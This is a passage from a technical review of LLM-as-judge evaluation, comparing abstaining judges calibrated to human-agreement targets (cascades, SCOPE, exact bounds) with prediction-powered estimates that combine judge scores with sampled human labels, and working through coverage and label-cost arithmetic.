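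Splitting one dataset repeatedly adds a subtler problem, because a calibration half with fewer disagreements than average leaves a test half with more. Suppose 200 items clear some threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 26 of them. Agreement is then 87%, so the threshold meets an 85% target. If 100 of the items go into the calibration set, the threshold passes only when they contain 10 disagreements or fewer. The other 100 then contain at least 16, and the accepted verdicts miss the target. About one split in seven passes this threshold, and every one of those splits counts as a failure, even though the threshold meets the target across all 200 items. The effect shrinks when the test set is much larger than the calibration set, but Jin and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets.

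Splits in which the cascade accepts nothing could also matter. They count as harmless under the guarantee, but Jung and colleagues seem to have counted them as failures, since they report 0% coverage and 0% success for Mistral-7B alone in one test. If Jin and colleagues did the same, the Qwen cascade's 31.0% coverage and 46.9% success on HH-RLHF could mean about 66% coverage in the successful splits and none in the others. Users would then have lost coverage in those other splits but received no bad labels.

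None of this explains the study's oddest numbers. When Jin and colleagues used the judge's own probability as the confidence score on HH-RLHF, the Qwen cascade covered 58.6% of items and the Mistral cascade 72.3%, yet neither met the target in any of 1,000 splits. To average 58.6% coverage, a cascade must accept items in at least 586 splits. All of those missed the target, whereas a valid test should accept a bad threshold in about 100. Either the averages leave out splits where the cascade accepted nothing, or something went wrong in the test or the data. For example, the program might start at a confidence threshold of 0.999 and keep it even when it fails the test. An overconfident judge would score many items that high, and the program would accept them all. This is a guess, but irregular confidence could not produce the same result in a correct test.

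Another discrepancy supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues include GPT-4 with a heuristic threshold as a baseline. This baseline doesn't use the cascades, so its results should be the same whichever cascade it is compared with. Yet its coverage of TL;DR is 71.2% in the comparison with the Qwen cascade and 82.6% in the comparison with the Mistral cascade. Chance can't explain an 11-point difference between averages over 1,000 splits. The two comparisons must have used different items, or the baseline must have used a different judge from the one described.

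The study shows that people who apply this method can end up with a judge that misses its target, and that the miss isn't visible in the coverage figure. It doesn't establish why the judge misses. To settle that, Jin and colleagues would need to report the average agreement of the accepted verdicts, the number of empty splits and the success rate of each judge in the cascade. There is still fairly good evidence that the bound works when applied correctly. Jung and colleagues' success rates were repeatedly just above 90%. Badshah and colleagues, who used the same kind of bound to check factual answers, found the observed error at or below the limit in every configuration they tried, although they left subjective judgements to future work.

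### Tied pairs

A test can also meet its agreement target because the researchers removed tied pairs beforehand, where a verdict of A or B can never match the human label.

Suppose people would call 200 of 1,000 pairs ties. On the other 800, a judge accepts 60% of its verdicts and matches people on 85% of those, giving 480 accepted verdicts and 408 matches. A researcher who had removed the ties would report 60% coverage at 85% agreement. If the ties are kept and the judge also accepts its verdict on 60 of them, it has 540 accepted verdicts but still 408 matches, so agreement drops to just under 76%. If it abstains on every tie, agreement stays at 85% but coverage drops to 48%.

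One reply is to leave the ties in the calibration set. Calibration then tightens the threshold until the target holds, which lowers coverage instead of letting bad labels through. This fits the results on Auto-J, which includes ties, where the cascade met its target but declined to judge more than half the items.

Jung and colleagues also have some evidence that their judges tend to decline the pairs that people find close. They had three to five annotators label each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. At a 90% target, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs the cascade decided, against 81.5% on those it declined. The difference is statistically significant but modest, so the cascade probably still decides a fair number of close pairs.

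Whether errors on ties matter depends on what the labels are for. If people have no preference between two answers, picking one at random does little harm to a leaderboard. But a judge biased towards long answers picks the longer one in every tie, so its errors add up in favour of the wordier chatbot.

### Averages and subgroups

An agreement target applies to the average over all accepted verdicts. Out of 1,000 such verdicts, the judge might match people on 90% of 900 everyday questions and 55% of 100 medical ones. Overall agreement would be 86.5%, which would meet an 85% target, even though the medical labels would be little better than chance.

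A search found no study that measured this failure in an abstaining judge, so the concern is still theoretical. The retest makes it plausible, because the same judge with the same kind of score can rank verdicts much better on one dataset than on another. With simulated annotators, Qwen2.5-72B had an AUROC of 0.75 on Chatbot Arena and 0.61 on AlpacaEval. A single threshold set on the pooled data could easily produce different agreement on each dataset.

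Jung and colleagues' method tests each judge in the cascade separately, so good verdicts from GPT-4 can't make up for poor ones from Mistral-7B. But users care about groups such as topics, languages or kinds of request, and a user who wants the target to hold in each group has to calibrate for each. At an 85% target, a group in which the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time needs about 100 accepted calibration verdicts to pass. If the judge accepts half its verdicts, that means 200 labelled items per group, or 2,000 for ten groups, and more if the user wants a single error level to cover all ten.

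*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* takes a different approach, in a system where several models debate a question and either act on the answer or pass it to a person. For each new case, the system finds the most similar cases in the calibration data and computes a lower bound on how often its answers to them were right. It acts only if that bound is high enough, so a medical question would be judged by the system's record on similar cases. The drawback is that the guarantee no longer holds for all data. It depends on the assumption that cases the system treats as similar have similar error rates, which the calibration labels alone can't prove.

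### When later data differ

The guarantee also no longer holds if the items change after calibration. Disagreement on accepted verdicts could rise from 13% to 20% while coverage stayed the same, and only new human labels would show the increase.

Jung and colleagues reply with a test in which no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test items. The 85% target held, with some loss of coverage, as did every other target they tried. The success rate was 100% at a 70% target and between 90.7% and 92.5% at targets from 75% to 90%. These results answer the narrow objection that a threshold works only for the chatbots it was set on.

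Jung and colleagues divided the chatbots at random, so those in the test half had no reason to be systematically better than those in the calibration half. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the target level of agreement would hold for a newer generation, whose answers may be longer, more polished and closer to each other in quality. People may also disagree more about those answers at any given level of the judge's confidence. A fair test would calibrate on an older generation of chatbots and measure agreement on a newer one. It would also change the questions, since users of a coding assistant ask different things from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Until someone runs that test, a developer who reuses old calibration labels can only check whether the judge meets the target on new items by collecting more labels.

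## The case for combining judge scores with a sample of human labels

A developer who has to label new items to check a judge can sometimes do without the abstention threshold. Estimating how often one chatbot beats another doesn't require the right verdict on every pair. People can label a random sample of pairs, and the share a chatbot wins estimates its win rate across the whole pool. The judge scores every pair without abstaining, and its scores make the estimate more precise. Those who favour this approach argue that many evaluators need only such an estimate, and don't have to solve the harder problem of deciding which individual verdicts to trust.

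### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs of answers from two chatbots, X and Y. A pair scores 1 if X wins and 0 if Y wins. The judge scores every pair and gives X 58% of them. People label a random 1,000 pairs and give X 54% of those. On the same 1,000 pairs, the judge gave X 59%. The judge therefore seems to be about 5 points too generous to X, and the developer takes those points off its overall average:

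58% − (59% − 54%) = 53%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this correction into a general method for using machine predictions in statistics. They note that for a simple average it is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians have long used. The correction doesn't require a good judge, because the human-labelled sample measures the judge's mean error directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased regardless of how many items the judge scores or people label.

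The judge's scores help correct for chance differences between the sample and the whole pool. The human labels alone would have put X's win rate at 54%. The judge gave X 59% of the sample but only 58% of the whole pool, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many pairs that X wins. The correction subtracts that one point, which lowers the estimate to 53%. But if the judge's scores have little to do with people's preferences, the adjustment only adds noise.

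Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the adjustment a weight, w:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, a weight of 0.6 gives 53.4%. The developer estimates the best weight from the labelled sample, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero. In large samples, the estimate is then at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

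### How many labels the judge saves

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. It is 1 if the two always match and 0 if the judge's scores don't help predict the human scores.

Let σ² be the variance of the human scores and τ² that of the judge's. With n human labels and no judge, the estimated average has a variance of σ²/n. If the judge has scored so many items that its overall average is practically exact, the weighted estimate has a variance of

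(σ² − 2wρστ + w²τ²) ÷ n

This is smallest at w = ρσ/τ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. If people alone would need n* labels to reach some level of precision, the combination needs

n = n*(1 − ρ²)

The number of human labels needed therefore falls by the fraction ρ². Without a judge, estimating a win rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,067 human labels. With a judge whose correlation with people is ρ = 0.6, it takes about 683.

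Most studies of judges report agreement rather than correlation. If two chatbots are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The table uses that rule to show how many labels are needed for the same 3-point margin.

| Judge's agreement with people | ρ | Labels with w = 1 | Labels with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
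| 70% | 0.4 | 1,281 | 897 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 854 | 683 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 427 | 385 |

A judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs saves 36% of the human labels. At 70% agreement, the unweighted correction needs more human labels than using no judge.

### Large and small pools

For a big project, most of the saving comes from sampling rather than from the judge. With a million pairs, a random sample cuts the number of human labels from a million to about 1,067. Adding the judge then saves another 384.

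With an abstaining judge, people have to label a fixed share of the pool, so the number of human labels grows in proportion to the pool's size. But the number needed to estimate an average soon levels off as the pool grows. The next table compares the two for a developer who wants to estimate the win rate on a particular pool to within 3 points. The abstaining judge has 60% coverage, and its column excludes calibration labels.

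| Pairs in the pool | Escalated items at 60% coverage | Random sample, no judge | Random sample with judge (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 517 | 406 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 965 | 640 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 1,066 | 683 |

With 1,000 pairs the two approaches need about the same number of labels. With a million, abstention needs nearly 600 times as many.

The comparison assumes the developer wants one average. Each further average needs its own labels, because a judge that overrates one chatbot may underrate another. Suppose a pool of 100,000 pairs covers ten chatbots on ten topics, with 1,000 pairs for each combination. Estimating all 100 win rates to within 3 points takes about 40,600 labels, roughly as many as an abstaining judge with 60% coverage would escalate.

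Public leaderboards may choose which chatbots to compare next based on earlier votes, in which case the labels are no longer a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case.

### Planning a study in advance

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same reasoning to work out, before a study starts, how many human reviews it will need. She focuses on clinical evaluations, where each review takes an expert's time. She objects that researchers commonly collect expert ratings to show that a judge agrees with experts, then discard those ratings and rely on the judge.

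In her two-stage design, the judge first rates all N items. Experts then rate a random subsample, drawn using selection probabilities that the investigator sets for each item. Because the investigator knows these probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts the experts' ratings badly.

Kim treats the N items as a sample from a wider population, so N also limits the precision. If n* is the number of ratings a study with experts alone would need, her variance formula gives

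n = n*(1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

As N grows, this falls towards the floor of n*(1 − ρ²) derived above.

In Kim's main example, experts alone would need 200 ratings and ρ² is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 expert ratings are enough. With 100 expert ratings, 400 judged items are enough. Running the judge on more items helps much less when it predicts poorly. When experts alone would need 100 ratings, doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 cuts the expert ratings needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

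These cases are calculations, not experiments, and a ρ² of 0.70 is optimistic for chatbot answers. Under the rule in the first table, that value corresponds to about 92% agreement. GPT-4 matched people on about 78.5% of Jung and colleagues' Chatbot Arena pairs, which would give a ρ² of about 0.32. Kim's example would then need about 140 expert ratings instead of 65.

The investigator also has to estimate ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot study that itself uses human labels. Kim warns that an overestimate leaves the study with too few human ratings. If the pilot suggested 0.70 but the true value was 0.50, the 65 ratings would give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 8.7 points instead of 6.9. She recommends planning with a deliberately low estimate of ρ².

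### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

A developer who has just trained a new model often has to evaluate it with an older and weaker one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that in that case judge scores can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased method can beat the formula above if people label a random sample and both people and judge give yes-or-no scores. The second shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the correct score on at least half the items, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

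If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, the judge makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. At best, it catches all ten wrong answers but also marks ten correct ones as wrong. Half of its "wrong" marks are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and the saving is 44%. If it instead misses five wrong answers and marks five correct ones as wrong, the saving falls to about 20%.

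A judge can have high agreement with the correct scores and still save no human labelling. In this example, a judge that marked a random tenth of the answers as wrong would agree with the correct score 82% of the time, and its average score would be right. But ρ would be zero, because its marks would be unrelated to which answers are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on existing benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly halved the human labels needed for some models but did not reach half for any. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings were often much smaller, and they exceeded half only when the strongest judges scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the savings, but not above half for models as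 good as the judge.

This limit doesn't cover every win rate. When two chatbots are evenly matched, each wins about half the time, so a judge with 80% agreement doesn't meet the second condition. The formula still applies, and by it a judge with balanced errors would have to agree with people on about 85% of pairs to halve the labels. A judge can also save more labels if judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit becomes a quarter of the original labels rather than half.

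A recent test with real votes found a much smaller saving. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) estimated the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, a 2023 version of GPT-4, from 5,360 human comparisons on Chatbot Arena. It won 76% of them. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 72% of these pairs, less often than a rule that always named GPT-4-1106-Preview the winner, which would have agreed on 76%. The correlation was only 0.18, so ρ² was 0.033. Estimating this win rate to within 3 points would take about 779 human labels without the judge, and using the judge would save about 26 of them.

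GPT-5.2 agreed with the human votes on only 68% of all 39,716 pairs without a tie, even though it is much newer than the judges in Jung and colleagues' experiments. This is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will agree with these votes more often. It doesn't show that newer judges are worse, because the two studies used different pairs and prompts.

Xu and Sun improved the result by using the judge's scores only where they expected the judge to agree with people. They trained a simple classifier to predict this from the text of a question and its two answers. They left out the other scores in both the labelled sample and the unlabelled pool, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With 100 to 500 human labels, this gave clearly smaller errors than the weighted correction, which had barely improved on human labels alone. But training the classifier also takes human labels, and a full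 count of the saving has to include them.

### Using confidence to choose what people label

The judge's confidence can also guide which items people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask a model to label every text and state its confidence as a number. People are then more likely to label texts the model is less confident about. Under the best rule, a text's chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. Since that error is unknown in advance, the researchers predict it from the stated confidence and update the prediction as human labels come in.

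Choosing items this way would normally distort the average, because difficult texts would be overrepresented. The estimator corrects for that by dividing each human correction by the item's chance of selection, π:

estimate = average over all items of [w × model's label + (human label − w × model's label) ÷ π]

The second part applies only to texts that people labelled. A labelled text that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar texts that nobody labelled.

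An abstaining judge also sends its least confident items to people, but once the user has set the threshold, people never review the items above it. Gligorić and colleagues give every item some chance of human review, so the sample can include the judge's confident mistakes, and the human labels can be used to correct the average.

They tested the method with GPT-4o on three kinds of text. The table gives the gain in effective sample size with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the 500 labels gave the same precision as 650 randomly chosen ones without the model. The last column gives the share of 100 trials in which a 90% confidence interval based only on the model's labels contained the value from the full human-labelled dataset. That share should be about 90%.

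| Quantity estimated | Gain, items chosen by confidence | Gain, items chosen at random | Model-only intervals containing the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and a headline's stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
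| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The confidence-based method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match 1,000 chosen at random. This is the basis for the paper's claim of at least 25% fewer labels in each task.

The comparison with random selection makes choosing by confidence look better than it is. The random version always gave the model's labels full weight, while the confidence-based version used the best weight. A better weight alone would have removed the random version's two negative gains. The last two rows are the only simple averages, so they are the closest to a win rate. Choosing by confidence added 9 and 3 percentage points to the gain in those rows.

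The result for the headlines is a strong reason not to use a model's labels without correction. GPT-4o's labels matched people's more closely on these headlines than on the other texts, but used alone they gave an association in the wrong direction, and the interval missed the value in every trial.

Kim's calculations also suggest that choosing which items experts rate saves only a little more labelling. In one example, the judge rates 500 items of a kind it predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (ρ² = 0.3). Experts alone would need 200 ratings. With the judge, the best split needs 94 expert ratings, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Kim compares this with a poor split that needs 195, but her formula gives about 102 for a plain random sample, so the best split saves only about 8% over random sampling. Across the cases she compares, the saving is at most 12.9%.

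### Dropping the declined items

A win rate calculated only from an abstaining judge's accepted verdicts can be badly wrong, even if every one of those verdicts is right.

Suppose people would prefer model X's answer on 500 of 1,000 pairs. The judge accepts its verdict on 600 pairs, mostly coding questions, where X is strong, and X wins 360 of them. It abstains on the other 400, mostly essays, where people would prefer X on only 140. The accepted verdicts give X a win rate of 60%, ten points too high. Judging more pairs would not help, because the judge would keep abstaining on the kind of question on which X does badly. Dorner and colleagues object to Jung and colleagues' method because abstention can bias an evaluation if it is related to how well the evaluated model performs.

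Labelling all 400 declined pairs would remove the error, but a random 100 of them would do nearly as well. If X wins 35 of the 100, the developer can combine the two groups in proportion to their size:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%

In practice the accepted verdicts contain mistakes too, and an agreement target limits how many there are but doesn't stop them from all favouring the same side. At 90% agreement, 60 of the 600 accepted verdicts differ from the human label. If all 60 favour X, the finished set gives X 56% instead of 50%, even after people have labelled every declined pair. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge that doesn't abstain and has an agreement rate of r, the average score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, its scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

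The labels a user collects for calibration can correct both errors. If people labelled 500 random pairs from the same pool and ρ is 0.6, combining those labels with the judge's scores gives the win rate to within about 3.5 points. A developer who wants only the win rate doesn't need to escalate any pairs.

### When an average isn't enough

Supporters of abstention reply that an accurate average doesn't show which verdicts to trust. Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs for training a model, and the judge agrees with people on 80% of them. A random sample can show that about 20,000 of the judge's labels are wrong, but not which ones, so the model would train on them all. If an abstaining judge reached 90% agreement at 50% coverage, the developer would have 50,000 labels, about 5,000 of them wrong.

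Judges are commonly used to compare models. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists reward modelling for reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic training data. When filtering, a developer may be able to discard the items the judge declines and pay only for calibration labels. The training data would then contain fewer hard cases, much as the win rate above left out the essays.

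An average error rate is even less useful for a single decision. If a judge checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them, knowing that it wrongly approves 4% of answers doesn't help the company decide whether to release a particular answer or send it to a person. A confidence threshold gives the company a rule for that decision, although the agreement target still applies only to the released answers as a group.

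## How coverage falls as the required agreement rises

A company that lets a judge release chatbot answers has to choose an agreement target for them. Raising the target from 90% to 95% halves the disagreement the company will tolerate, but coverage can fall by much more than half. The size of the drop depends on how quickly agreement declines as the judge's confidence falls.

### Five bands of confidence

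Suppose a judge gives a verdict on 1,000 items, and the user sorts them by confidence into five bands of 200. From the most confident band to the least, the judge agrees with people 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 55% of the time. Overall, it agrees with them on 780 items, or 78%.

A 90% target allows one disagreement for every ten accepted verdicts. The top band has 200 verdicts, so it allows 20 disagreements. It contains only 10, which leaves room for 10 more. The second band also has 200 verdicts and contains exactly the 20 disagreements it allows. In the third band, each verdict allows 0.1 of a disagreement but adds 0.2 on average, so the user can accept 100 verdicts before reaching the limit. The user can therefore accept 500 of the 1,000 verdicts, which is 50% coverage. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

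| Target | Coverage | Disagreements among accepted verdicts | Agreement of the least confident verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 100% | 220 | 55% |
| 80% | 92% | 184 | 55% |
| 85% | 73% | 110 | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 50 | 80% |
| 95% | 20% | 10 | 95% |

Above 95% there is no coverage at all, because even the top band falls short.

Each step of five points costs more coverage than the one before: 19 points from 80% to 85%, then 23, then 30. To see why, let c be coverage, A the agreement among accepted verdicts, and m the agreement of the least confident verdicts among them. If the user drops a small share ε of all items from the bottom of the accepted set, agreement among the rest becomes

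(cA − εm) ÷ (c − ε) ≈ A + ε(A − m)/c

Raising the required agreement by one point therefore lowers coverage by about c ÷ (A − m) points. At the 80% target that is 0.92 ÷ 0.25, or 3.7 points, and at the 90% target it is 0.50 ÷ 0.10, or 5 points. The loss is larger at 90% because the verdicts being dropped are closer in quality to the average, so the user has to drop more of them to raise it by the same amount.

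Each additional human label also removes fewer disagreements as the target rises. Raising the target from 80% to 85% sends 187 more items to people and removes 74 disagreements from the finished set, or about 2.5 labels per disagreement removed (counting people's labels as correct). That rises to 3.9 labels between 85% and 90%, and 7.5 between 90% and 95%.

The last column of the table shows a drawback of setting a target for average agreement. At an 80% target, the user keeps 120 verdicts that are barely better than a coin toss, because the top bands keep the average high enough. Someone who wants every accepted verdict to have at least an 80% chance of matching people would stop after the third band, which gives 60% coverage and 88% agreement.

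If confidence were unrelated to agreement, no level of coverage would meet a required agreement above 78%. A confidence score can also be informative only up to a point. In the web page study by Dooskin, raising the required margin of votes cut coverage from 100% to 49%, then to 38% and 25%. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.14 to 0.29 at the first step, but was then 0.30 and 0.27. The intervals around these figures are wide, but there is no sign that the two strictest settings improved agreement further.

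### A measured curve

Jung and colleagues published the most complete curve for a cascade, from a test in which they calibrated on some chatbots in Chatbot Arena and evaluated others.

| Target | Coverage | Average agreement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 91.4% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 80.8% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 90.1% |

As the required agreement rises from 80% to 90%, coverage falls at almost the same rate as in the five-band example, but it is 18 to 20 points lower. Raising the requirement from 85% to 90% lowers coverage by 23.6 points, so a developer with a million pairs would have to send 236,000 more to people.

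When the required agreement is low, the cascade itself reduces coverage. GPT-4 without abstention matched people on about 78% of Chatbot Arena pairs, so it could probably have decided all of them at a 75% target, but the cascade declined 8.6%. In the cascade, GPT-4 has to meet the target on the pairs that the cheaper judges declined. Those pairs are presumably harder, and GPT-4 may not reach 75% agreement on some of them. A user with a low target could therefore save more human labels by using GPT-4 alone, but would pay more.

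The average agreement achieved, 90.1%, is closer to the 90% target than the calibration method would suggest. At 31.8% coverage, a calibration set of 500 contains about 159 accepted verdicts. The exact binomial bound then allows a single judge at most 10 disagreements, so the judge must match people on about 94% of those verdicts. A cascade must meet a stricter requirement because it splits δ among its judges. Agreement on new pairs should therefore be well above 90%. The change of chatbots could have lowered it, but then more than the reported 9% of splits should have missed the target. The discrepancy is unexplained, so strictly applying the bound might give lower coverage than the table shows.

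### SCOPE's rule

Badshah and colleagues tested a different method, SCOPE, at targets from 75% to 95%. Its acceptance rule is the budget from the five-band example with a small reserve. For each candidate threshold, the user counts the calibration items that clear it (n) and the disagreements among them (k). Every match adds α to a balance, and every disagreement subtracts 1 − α. The threshold qualifies if the balance is at least 1:

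αn − k ≥ 1

The reserve of 1 covers the next item. If the judge accepts that item and disagrees with people, the balance falls by 1 − α, which is less than 1. The user then takes the loosest threshold that qualifies, even if some stricter ones do not.

Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 items had exactly the five bands above. At a 90% target, the balance is 10 after each of the first two bands. It then falls by 0.1 with each verdict in the third band and reaches 1 after 90 verdicts, so SCOPE would accept 490 verdicts in total, compared with 500 if the user knew the true agreement rates.

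The uncertainty score starts from the two-order average described earlier. If p is the average probability the judge gives answer A, the score is its entropy:

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when p is 0.5 and the judge has no preference. In the bread example, where p was 0.70, entropy is 0.61. Since entropy falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction, ranking pairs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how far p is from 0.5. Calculating entropy requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

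### SCOPE at different targets

Badshah and colleagues split 2,000 pairs into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. The table gives average coverage for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B. MT-Bench is the set of chatbot comparisons labelled by experts. Dashes mark points that the paper plots without giving their values.

| Target | Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench |
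|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 80% | – | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 85% | – | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 95% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 7.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B could keep 99.8% coverage on Chatbot Arena at a 75% agreement target because it already matched people on 75.1% of pairs without abstaining. At higher targets, coverage falls sharply even for the larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B. On MT-Bench, it loses 16 points of coverage between 80% and 85% agreement, 25 points between 85% and 90%, and 47 points between 90% and 95%.

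For the larger judges on Chatbot Arena, Badshah and colleagues print coverage only at the 90% target, but another of their experiments supplies a second point. They flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, to imitate careless annotation, and kept the target at 90%. A verdict that matches the true label with probability a matches the flipped label with probability

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

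To reach 90% agreement with the flipped labels, the judge must agree with the clean labels 94.4% of the time. The experiment therefore shows roughly what coverage would be at a 94.4% target with clean labels. The results support this, since accepted verdicts disagreed with the clean test labels 4.8% to 5.6% of the time, close to the 5.6% the formula gives.

| Judge, on Chatbot Arena | Unfiltered agreement | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at about 94.4% |
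|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1% | 43.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.9% | 46.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.1% | 55.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 58.3% | 33.1% |

The best judge for one agreement target may not be the best for another. Llama-3.1-70B covers the most pairs at a 90% target, but Qwen2.5-14B covers the most at 94.4%, because its coverage falls by only 5 points between the two targets while Llama's falls by 25. Neither a judge's unfiltered agreement nor its size is enough to predict how well it will do at a strict target.

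Badshah and colleagues also flipped 10% of the labels. The same reasoning then gives an agreement of 0.1 + 0.8a, which reaches the 90% target only if the judge is perfect (a = 1). Coverage on Chatbot Arena fell to between 1% and 9%. Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, so this isn't an estimate of how noisy Chatbot Arena is. But a user who sets a strict target should first find out how often annotators agree with each other, because errors in the calibration labels make the target harder to reach than it appears.

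### What a strict target costs in calibration labels

A stricter agreement target also requires more evidence before the user can accept any of the judge's verdicts. The table shows the minimum number of accepted calibration verdicts a threshold needs to qualify if no disagreements are observed, and if one is. These minimums come from the exact bound with δ = 0.1.

| Target | Exact bound, no disagreement | Exact bound, one disagreement | SCOPE, no disagreement | SCOPE, one disagreement |
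|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 20 | 40 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 100 | 200 |

When no verdicts disagree with the human labels, SCOPE needs at least 1/α verdicts, where α is the tolerated disagreement, so halving α doubles this minimum. Halving α also roughly doubles the minimum for the exact bound, which needs a little over twice as many verdicts as SCOPE.

People have to label many more items than the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 5.2% of its verdicts, as Qwen2.5-7B did at the 95% target, people have to label about 385 items to get 20 accepted verdicts and about 865 to get 45. At a 99% target and 5% coverage, SCOPE needs 2,000 labels and the exact bound needs 4,600.

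Even then, an adequate judge would often fail to qualify. Suppose its most confident verdicts match people's 99.5% of the time, above a 99% target. The chance that 230 of them contain no disagreement is 0.995^230, or 32%, so a user who labels only the minimum would reject this judge about 68% of the time.

For more moderate targets, a few hundred calibration labels are enough. At a 90% target on Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-70B with SCOPE covered 43.1% of pairs after calibration on 50 items, 55.7% after 200 and 58.4% after 1,000. The last 800 labels added 2.7 points of coverage, so they save more labelling than they require only if the pool contains more than about 30,000 pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, they added 5.9 points, and the break-even pool is about 14,000 pairs.

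### Average and high-probability promises

SCOPE needs fewer calibration labels partly because it guarantees the target agreement only on average over calibration sets, whereas the exact bound guarantees it for a given calibration set with probability 1 − δ. With a 90% target and δ = 0.1, at least nine in ten users of the exact bound would get accepted verdicts that meet the target. SCOPE's guarantee would still hold if half its users got 8% disagreement and the other half, with equal coverage, got 12%.

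The difference shows in how many disagreements each rule allows at a 90% target:

| Accepted calibration verdicts | Exact bound allows | SCOPE allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 200 | 14 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 99 |

SCOPE always allows one disagreement fewer than the target rate itself would. In that respect it resembles point-estimate calibration, which met the target in only about half of Jung and colleagues' splits when GPT-4 was the judge. Badshah and colleagues don't report how often SCOPE met the target, but their figures for Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge pairs, allow a rough estimate. At a 90% target on Chatbot Arena, disagreement averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the splits were spread symmetrically around the average, about 46% of them missed the target. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test items rather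 than from the threshold, but a user who needs a nine-in-ten chance of meeting the target can't rely on SCOPE for it.

The stronger guarantee reduces coverage by an amount that depends on the size of the calibration set. In the five-band example, the highest possible coverage at a 90% agreement target is 50%. The next table gives coverage for calibration sets that happen to match the five bands exactly, when the search using the exact bound starts at the end of the top band.

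| Calibration items | SCOPE | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48% | about 29% |
| 1,000 | 49% | about 42% |
| 5,000 | 50% | about 46% |

Both columns use the same judge, items and confidence scores. With 500 labels, the choice of guarantee alone changes coverage by about 19 percentage points.

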